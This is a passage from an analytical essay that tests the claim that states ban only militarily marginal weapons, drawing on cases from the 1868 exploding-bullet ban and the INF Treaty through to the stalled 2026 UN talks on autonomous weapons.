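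The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all that spending, because some of the governments also wanted to overturn the existing order. In their model, a state can also reward its rival for disarming by making concessions in their dispute. Real governments may be unable or unwilling to do that, in which case an agreement can fail even if inspection is safe.

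The comparison of two Cold War negotiations has a similar weakness. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. The Interim Agreement of 1972, signed on the same day as the missile-defence treaty, needed no inspectors because it limited silos and submarine launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves.

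Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which made an agreement easier to check. But they also note in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up in land-based missiles, so it also had less to lose from an agreement.

### The missile treaty of 1987

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing any land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

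Both armed forces had reasons to want the missiles. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Western Europe, and the American Pershing II threatened Soviet leaders with an attack with only minutes of warning. NATO's supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, publicly opposed giving up the American missiles. Soviet officers particularly resented the loss of a new short-range missile, the SS-23, which they said could not fly far enough to fall under the ban.

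The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the trade was more even than that ratio because the Pershing II threatened the Soviet homeland, while the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States. Each side gave up its own missiles to get rid of the other's. In the model, this kind of trade explains why states would ban a useful weapon.

The missiles were mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles. Officials in Washington later realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories and might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal plant. The Central Intelligence Agency wanted to drop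 inspections altogether.

The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the missile's container. Inspectors could tell whether a missile was an SS-20 while learning very little about an SS-25. The treaty also allowed inspectors to confirm the initial count, watch the missiles being destroyed and visit declared sites at short notice.

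Coe and Vaynman think the agreement became possible because both governments decided that such inspections were safe. On the Soviet side, they cite an August 1986 Politburo meeting about inspecting conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him, apparently because they thought inspections would embarrass the army without endangering the country.

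This account probably gives the inspections too much credit. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, which would have made the same risks easier to accept. But the scanner did remove an obstacle, and the two sides were still arguing about inspections long after they had agreed on which missiles to destroy.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later said that Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, but the United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. Continuing the inspections after 2001 might not have shortened this delay, because they concentrated on declared sites. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of building launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles.

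The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, blames Russia's violation for the collapse. Ford had been a senior American arms-control official and was defending his government's position, though its NATO allies also accepted the charge. Both countries had other reasons to dislike the treaty. President Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that several other countries were free to have the missiles Russia had given up, and American commanders wanted similar missiles to match those of China, which the treaty did not bind. The ban therefore put each party at a growing disadvantage against rivals outside it.

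### Limits and substitutes

Realists can point out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union came close to giving up nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty eliminated only a few per cent of their nuclear weapons, and missiles on submarines, bombers and long-range land-based missiles could still hit most of the same targets. The treaty also did not require them to destroy the warheads, and the United States rebuilt Pershing II warheads as bombs for aircraft. Because other weapons could replace them, the banned missiles added less military value than the two armies' enthusiasm for them suggests, although few of the substitutes could strike as quickly and accurately.

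Ford also observes that the 1972 agreements mainly limited how many weapons each side could have, not what type. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why rivals might prefer such limits for their most important weapons. A few hidden nuclear weapons change little if each side may keep a hundred, but they could be decisive if both have promised to have none, so a total ban needs much closer inspection. A weapon's usefulness therefore makes a total ban harder to maintain, even if it does not prevent every agreement.

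These replies defend a narrower claim than the slogan that states ban only useless weapons. Royse thought that rules could restrain a weapon if they put no state at a disadvantage, and a well-designed treaty between two equals meets that condition. The 1987 treaty still refutes the slogan, because generals on both sides valued the missiles and their governments destroyed them anyway. It is weaker evidence that states will keep obeying such a ban, because the two countries complied while their relations were improving and they had little need for the missiles, and Russia appears to have cheated once it wanted them again.

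### After New START

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty to limit their nuclear forces, in 2010. According to Freedman, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Russia suspended the treaty's inspections and exchanges of information in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

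In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington showed no interest and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). When the treaty ended, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

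Both countries can exceed the old limits without building new missiles by adding stored warheads to their existing missiles. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had confirmed it was ready to do this and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. He added that it was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). Gatilov blamed Washington for the treaty's end and did not dwell on Russia's suspension of inspections, which had made it harder to check how many warheads each missile carried.

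Some American analysts think the whole effort to limit these weapons was misguided. NIPP (2026), a think tank that supports strong nuclear forces, mocks academics who assume that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States and its rivals cannot agree on anything meaningful because it wants to preserve the existing order and they want to change it. The history only partly supports this view. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but the two sides did not begin destroying existing missiles until the Cold War was easing.

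Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China's rise makes that much harder, because a treaty between Washington and Moscow now leaves a third large nuclear power free to expand its arsenal. In the model, a ban between two states no longer returns each to 0 if a third keeps arming.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. Their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.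 The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1964, when a freeze would have left it behind. It accepted limits only after it had largely caught up. If China reasons the same way, it is unlikely to accept limits until it has many more weapons.

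## Refined versions of the claim, compared across the cases

No agreement in the table below clearly passes the three-part test, which requires that the weapon was useful, that the agreement banned it, and that states obeyed the ban when tempted to break it. This includes the two missile treaties, although senior officers wanted the weapons that these treaties restricted. The second column shows how valuable armed forces and governments thought the weapon was when they made the agreement.

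| Agreement | Value as judged at the time | Kind of restraint | Compliance under pressure | Three-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Some, against wagons | Ban on use | Armies later ignored most of it | Fails on obedience |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Low, then rising | Ban on use | Air forces ignored it | Fails on value in 1899, on obedience later |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Ban on use | Collapsed in the First World War | Fails on obedience |
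| Expanding bullets, 1899 | High in Britain, low elsewhere | Ban on use | No proven breach in a century | Doubtful |
| Gas, 1925 | Disputed | Ban on use | Italy and Iraq broke it; the main powers in Europe held back | Doubtful |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | Ban on possession | The Soviet Union cheated | Fails on value or obedience |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Officers wanted them; many doubted they would work | Limit | One Soviet breach; the US left in 2002 | Doubtful |
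| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | High | Ban on possession | Good at first; Russia probably cheated later | Doubtful |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low for great powers | Ban on possession | Syria cheated | Fails on value |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Uncertain | Ban on use | No real temptation yet | Untested |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Modest for most members, higher in Finland | Ban on possession | Five members left in 2025–26 | Fails on obedience |

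A ban that states do not keep can still be evidence against the thesis's claim about which bans they accept. Finland's decision to join the mine ban is evidence against that claim, although its withdrawal supports the claim about which bans states keep. Across the cases in the table, the thesis is better at predicting which bans states keep than which they accept.

Some entries are debatable. A reader who thinks soldiers still badly wanted expanding bullets, even after they had lawful bullets that tumble, would score that case as a pass.

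The gas case that comes closest to passing is American restraint towards Japan in the summer of 1945, when General Marshall wanted to use gas. But the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so it was not obeying a treaty.

Whether missile defence counts as militarily marginal depends on whether we go by the Joint Chiefs, who wanted it, or by the officials who expected it to fail. The United States kept to the 1987 treaty while some American commanders wanted missiles of the banned kind to match China's. This is some evidence that a state will obey a ban it is tempted to break, but the United States was not fighting China at the time.

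### Changing how value is measured

Hindsight would change several entries, and not all in the same direction. The balloon declaration would count as a ban on one of the most useful weapons of the twentieth century. The mine ban would look like a greater military sacrifice because of the war in Ukraine, while missile defence would look less valuable. A critic could then say that the delegates of 1899 gave up air power, although they had no idea they were doing so.

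The choice of measure matters at least as much. The American decision to destroy biological weapons is a striking counterexample if we measure only battlefield effect, but not if we measure value over replacement. Value over replacement also makes the 1987 missile treaty a weaker counterexample. Measuring relative advantage makes the Geneva Protocol look like a larger sacrifice for the United States, because the country had a large chemical industry.

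### Watts's six factors

Watts compares more than a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and finds six qualities that affect whether states will regulate them:

- effectiveness, which includes access (reaching enemies that other weapons cannot reach) and dominance (winning battles or wars);
- novelty;
- deployment, or how widely armed forces have adopted the weapon;
- medical compatibility, or whether military hospitals can treat the wounds by their usual methods;
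- disruptiveness, or how far the weapon threatens the existing military or social order;
- notoriety, or how bad its public reputation is.

He thinks effectiveness is probably the most important factor. An effective, widely deployed weapon that causes familiar wounds is usually hard to regulate, while a notorious weapon is easier to ban. Landmines, for example, were widely deployed, but campaigners overcame this by patiently making them notorious.

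Access helps explain why every serious restriction on bombers failed, since aircraft could reach places guns could not. Watts also uses access to explain why armies are still allowed to burn enemy soldiers but not to gas them. Fire and gas can both reach men in bunkers, but gas is slower, costs more and may blow back on the user. Marshall saw less of a difference between the two, since he proposed using gas when his troops already had flamethrowers.

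Watts finds that strong states often try to ban disruptive weapons, meaning powerful ones that would help weaker states, but rarely succeed. A medieval church council failed to suppress the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, and Britain failed to abolish the submarine. The biological weapons ban may be an exception, but a strong state's wish to keep a weapon from others is not enough to produce a working ban.

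Novelty is the weakest of the six factors, because Watts finds new weapons among those that states readily regulate and among those they resist regulating. He cites blinding lasers both as a new weapon that states were slow to regulate and as one they banned easily because nobody had deployed it. He gives the factors no fixed weights and concedes that politics, culture or religion may matter more than any of them. The theory is a useful checklist, but it fits almost any outcome.

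Watts's factors explain the 1987 missile treaty especially poorly. The missiles were effective, widely deployed and disruptive, so by his account they should have been hard to ban. Watts was writing about the law of war rather than bargains between two rivals, and his list leaves out what made this bargain possible, such as the small number of parties and the chance of detecting cheating.

### Military value against horribleness

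In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) separate two questions. The first is whether states want a ban, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. The second is whether a ban could work, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it in practice, whether states can check one another's compliance, and how many states must agree.

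Like Watts, they consider military value the most important influence. But they think it oversimplifies to say that no weapon with military value can be banned. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but so effective that the states that have them will not give them up.

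Their conditions explain the missile treaties much better than Watts's do. Only two governments had to agree, and each could check much of what the other did. The conditions also help explain why rules for bombers and submarines failed in war. A submarine crew could seldom rescue a merchant ship's sailors without endangering itself, and bomber crews often could not hit a factory without hitting the houses around it.

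Scharre and Lamberth think that complete bans on aircraft or submarines might have worked better than rules about how to use them. This is doubtful, because other naval powers refused when Britain proposed abolishing submarines. A complete ban is easier to obey because it is simple, but it also requires states to give up more.

They also count successes generously. They list exploding bullets among the weapons that states have largely succeeded in banning, although armies now use small explosive rounds against vehicles and aircraft. They also include mines and cluster munitions, but treaty withdrawals in 2025 soon weakened that judgment.

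"Horribleness" is a difficult category because it covers cruelty and danger to civilians as well as the risk that a weapon will upset the political order or start a war. A government can fear war for purely selfish reasons. The missile treaties fit the theory only if fear of war counts as horror, but if it does, a realist could accept most of the theory without giving morality any role.

Revulsion can also make a weapon a military disadvantage by endangering the soldiers who carry it. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet in the First World War, though it still worked, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it.

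### Nuclear non-use as a norm

The two theories weigh military value against other things, as if officers could measure it separately. Price and Tannenwald argue that norms help determine what officers consider useful. Their two examples are the neglect of gas between the wars and the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

For about ten years after Hiroshima, the United States had what some call a virtual monopoly on nuclear weapons. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, islands off the Chinese coast and the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, but used no nuclear weapons in any of them. In 1991 it effectively ruled them out against Iraq, although a small one might have worked well in the desert.

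Price and Tannenwald point out that most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima. The stigma came later, with the much larger hydrogen bomb, and then spread to every nuclear weapon, including small ones that might have been useful in battle. In their account, American leaders came to see these weapons as disproportionate and therefore of little military use. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald traces the taboo partly to a worldwide protest movement and partly to Cold War politics, and writes that using the weapons has become "practically unthinkable".

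Retaliation was a greater danger in those years than this account implies. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and its army could have attacked Western Europe even before that. Price and Tannenwald also acknowledge that American leaders worried about a shortage of bombs, doubtful military results and the opinion of allies, and that chance played a part. Some scholars prefer to call non-use a tradition, meaning a habit of restraint that each state keeps up because it wants the others to do the same.

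The nuclear case does not belong in the table because no nuclear-armed state has accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons. The fact that states have long refrained from using them is evidence against the idea that states will use any weapon that works, but it does not contradict the claim that states refuse to *ban* such weapons.

The norm theory also explains some of the other cases less well. Nobody considered a missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres more shameful than one with a range of 6,000, yet the 1987 INF Treaty banned only the first. The stigma against landmines did not stop five governments from leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

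A taboo can also conflict with another moral duty. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) uses Marshall's proposal to gas Japanese troops to argue that such conflicts can make a leader willing to break a taboo. A general who believes gas is wrong may also believe it is wrong to let his own soldiers die when gas could save them.

### Does usefulness override a taboo?

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested how ordinary Americans weigh a nuclear weapon's usefulness against the taboo. Several hundred people read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building an atomic bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional attack's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on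 the version of the story.

The experiment therefore varied the nuclear weapon's value over replacement while keeping the number of deaths the same. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when it was as likely to work as the conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely. Press and his colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Those who opposed using them seemed to fear mainly that other countries would follow the example and attack the United States or its allies.

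In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a study with a harder choice, modelled on the one President Truman faced in 1945. In the study's scenario, the United States could keep fighting Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported Sagan as saying that 60 per cent of the public supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid those losses. According to *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the two researchers concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously restrain a president.

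*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iranian scenario with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

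Usefulness clearly changed people's minds, but half of them still refused the smaller strike when it would have saved 40,000 of their own soldiers. Across the survey, people favoured continuing the ground war in about 70 per cent of their answers.

Support for a nuclear strike also depended on the options people were given. Among those first offered only the ground war or a nuclear strike that would kill two million, 27.6 per cent chose the strike. When the researchers added the option of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000, total support for nuclear use rose to 40 per cent. Many people said the smaller strike seemed acceptable by comparison.

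Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery think the Iranian scenario forces people into a false choice. According to UMass Amherst, they repeated the 2017 experiment but let some respondents answer in their own words. Most of these rejected both options and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve the strike. In *Breaking Bad?* (2020), Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen found that asking people whether they would support war crimes made them worse at recognising what the law forbids.

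A newer study by Sagan and Valentino, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, showed people arguments on both sides. Warnings about setting a precedent reduced support for nuclear use even after people had read counterarguments, while legal and moral arguments had much less effect. Carpenter and Montgomery may have found a larger effect because their participants saw no counterarguments.

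The worry that using nuclear weapons would set a precedent does not fully support either side of the debate. People who worry about this care about the rule against nuclear use, but they want to keep it because it protects them. This looks more like a tradition of mutual restraint than a taboo in the strict sense.

### Why public answers are weak evidence about governments

People who answer surveys do not command armies or face the consequences of their choices. The survey scenarios also give them unusually reliable information. In the 2024 survey, respondents read that a nuclear strike would shorten the war and prevent any further American deaths. No real adviser could promise a president that, and a president would also have to consider allies, later wars and the chance that the war would spread.

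Officials may think differently from the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial differences between the two groups. Logan's *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that this is partly because most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Non-use may therefore depend on the restraint of a few leaders, which surveys of the public do not measure.

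Public opinion can still influence those leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey of British members of parliament and British and American government employees. Telling some of them that the public supported a nuclear strike made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. A public that can be persuaded to support a nuclear strike might therefore weaken its leaders' restraint.

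All these experiments are about using a weapon in a crisis. A government that signs a treaty makes its choice in advance, usually in peacetime, and expects its rivals to give up something too. A person might support a ban for that reason and still want to break it when soldiers are dying.

### The limits of the comparison

Eleven agreements are too few to separate so many possible causes. Six factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The agreements are also not independent, because three came from the same conference in 1899 and several later ones built on earlier rules.

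The causes also tend to occur together. Gas was difficult to use, notorious and easy to define, so its history alone cannot show which of these mattered most. If no army has adopted a weapon, its value is usually unknown too. The two parties to the missile treaties were roughly equal and had fairly good ways of checking compliance, and it is hard to say whether either condition would have been enough alone.

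The table also leaves out bans that nobody proposed. Suppose there are 50 useful weapons and 50 marginal ones. Campaigners expect states to refuse most bans on useful weapons, so they propose banning only 5 of those, but 20 of the marginal ones. States accept 2 of the proposed bans on useful weapons and 8 of those on marginal ones. The acceptance rate is 40 per cent in both groups, so usefulness appears not to matter. Yet states have banned 16 per cent of all the marginal weapons and only 4 per cent of all the useful ones.

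If real campaigners choose their targets this way, a study of proposed bans will underestimate the effect of military value. Watts notes that campaigners now publish detailed studies of how poorly a weapon performs, which suggests that they expect a weapon's usefulness to be an obstacle to banning it. Some of the evidence about a weapon's value therefore comes from people who want to ban it.

A weapon's military value is hardest to measure before it has been used in war. Trials can show that a device works, but not how an enemy will adapt to it or how it will be improved. The five-year limit on the first balloon ban allowed for this uncertainty. The agreements in the table from 1972 onwards had no expiry date, so a government that found it had misjudged a weapon could only change the treaty, leave it or cheat.

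## Autonomous weapons

Governments have been debating autonomous weapons while armies are still learning what the weapons can do. The term covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human approval for each attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. This includes a drone that a person launches to search an area for tanks and attack any it finds, but not a remotely piloted drone, whose pilot chooses what to hit.

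Navies have used autonomous weapons for narrow purposes for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down by itself, because a sailor could not react in time. Few people object to this use. The dispute is about weapons that search a wide area for targets that may include people.

### Why armies want them

Radio jamming is probably the main reason autonomy has become attractive in Ukraine. Pilots steer small attack drones by a video link, which they often lose near the target, where the drone flies low and the signal is weak. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten ordinary drones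 for each hit, but fewer than two with the software. Drone makers have an interest in publicising such figures, but even half that improvement would be large.

Autonomy would also let armies use more drones at once, since each ordinary attack drone needs its own pilot. Computer Weekly's 2024 article *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* explains that waves of cheap drones can use up an enemy's stock of expensive weapons. It quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, as saying that pairing people with machines was one way to "get some quantitative mass back". Machines can also replace soldiers in the most dangerous places, which appeals to countries that struggle to recruit. South Korea has installed autonomous sentry guns along its border with the North.

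The other attraction is speed. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran, and want to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Software proposes these targets and people approve them, so the system is not an autonomous weapon, but one officer approving 1,000 targets an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each.

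### What a machine adds by choosing the target

The marginality thesis concerns the value of the weapon that states might ban, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover all drones. In the most common arrangement in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target and the software only steers the drone over the last stretch, which overcomes most of the jamming problem. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which nobody can jam, though the cable limits their range and can snag. The value a drone gains by also choosing its own target is therefore much smaller than the value of drones in general. That gain is greatest where no link to a pilot will work, or where an attack involves more drones than people can supervise.

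There is little evidence about weapons that select their own targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones, the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. Computer Weekly mentions reports that Russia and Ukraine were both using drones able to kill without oversight. Activists quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have used such drones in a few places, but not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that people still control the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely.

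Mistakes reduce the net value of autonomous weapons. A camera may not distinguish a man with a shovel from a man with a rifle, or a soldier who is surrendering from one who is attacking. A Ukrainian drone executive described an autonomous machine gun that fired indiscriminately when someone jammed its radio signals. An army has a selfish reason to avoid a weapon like that, since it might shoot the army's own soldiers.

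By late 2026, armies have good evidence that partly autonomous drones are valuable, but they can only estimate how much they would gain by letting the drones choose their own targets. Their governments are acting as though the gain could be large.

### What the thesis predicts

If the thesis is right, states may accept rules against uses they do not want, but the leading military powers will not accept a ban on weapons that choose human targets. If the United States, Russia and China bound themselves to such a ban even though their armed forces wanted the weapons, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

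A 2022 Chinese working paper gives an example of a ban that would have little military effect. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and listed five features of the unacceptable kind: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to exceed what its makers expected. Few generals would want a weapon that nobody could switch off. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, China could sign it and keep everything it is likely to build.

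A ban could also have little effect on military capability if "human control" meant very little. Computer Weekly cites an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 into Lavender, an AI system that listed about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers allegedly spent only 20 seconds checking most of the targets before approving an attack. If a treaty counted that as human control, an army could comply and lose almost no speed.

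The refined version of the thesis, in which strong states ban cheap weapons that would help weaker ones, leads to a different prediction. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Cheap drones can target expensive American ships and aircraft, so the United States might be expected to want a ban, for the reason Meselson gave against biological weapons, but it has resisted one. American officials may expect their lead in AI to outweigh the danger, or may doubt that a treaty would stop anybody else. Either way, the case counts against the idea that strong states reliably try to ban cheap, effective weapons.

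### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since May 2014 under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024), which supports a treaty, accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting the consensus rule to prevent progress.

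In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said it was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons.

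The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

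Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's proposal became weaker. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

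Løvold, whose employer Lex International wants a treaty, holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said Russia was deliberately filibustering, while American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. But Russia was already blocking the binding mandate that the United States also opposed, so the American delegates could be helpful without risking its adoption.

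The thesis predicts this result, but another possible explanation is that autonomy is especially hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a pilot's decision or attack by itself, depending on its software, so an inspector might need to read the code. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, that makes a ban unlikely to work even if every state wants it. But Russia objected to the word "negotiate" long before states had to agree on inspections. Most older treaties on the conduct of war don't provide for inspections, and Russia signed many of them.

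Under the consensus rule, Russia's refusal was enough to prevent negotiations, so the outcome doesn't show whether the United States, India or Israel would have blocked them alone. The majority could still write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines. Such a treaty could influence the states outside it but would not bind them. In an article for the Lieber Institute, the lawyer Natalie Nunn thinks a breakaway forum may be necessary. She suggests banning only weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating other kinds of autonomy. She also warns that the effects of delay would be hard to reverse, because targeting software spreads through training, purchasing and tactics, whereas armies can map and clear a minefield.

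### Votes and positions

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, votes on autonomous weapons every year. On 2 December 2024 it adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those abstaining (University of Padova Human Rights Centre). The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

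These majorities are poor evidence that states will give up a useful weapon. The resolutions do not restrict anything, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the 2025 resolution modest and says it failed to demand immediate negotiations. Most of the states that voted for it are also unlikely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. In 2023 one of its diplomats said that many delegations prioritized human control, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". India voted against the first Assembly resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

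American policy since 2012 has required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without requiring a person to approve each attack. The government prefers voluntary standards, and 50 countries had endorsed its declaration on responsible military AI by 2024. Its opposition to broader rules then hardened. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in November 2025. American diplomats said the later resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

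It is harder to tell whether China and Ukraine fit the claim. The Guardian reported that both expressed support for a new protocol in November 2026, or at least willingness to accept one. China's definition may explain its position. Ukraine's position is more surprising, since few countries need these weapons more. But a rule that allowed machines to steer towards a target chosen by a person would leave most of Ukraine's current drones legal. Ukraine would be a counterexample if it accepted a rule that banned drones it was using successfully.

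Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. All six have advanced arms industries, and several usually support humanitarian law, so resistance did not come only from governments that generally dislike such treaties.

### The promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on a much narrower restraint. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political promise that gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

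The United States and China probably gave up very little by agreeing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and nobody has produced good evidence that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles. A president who hands the decision to software gives up personal power and risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. Both countries also remained free to use AI to detect attacks, analyse intelligence and suggest responses.

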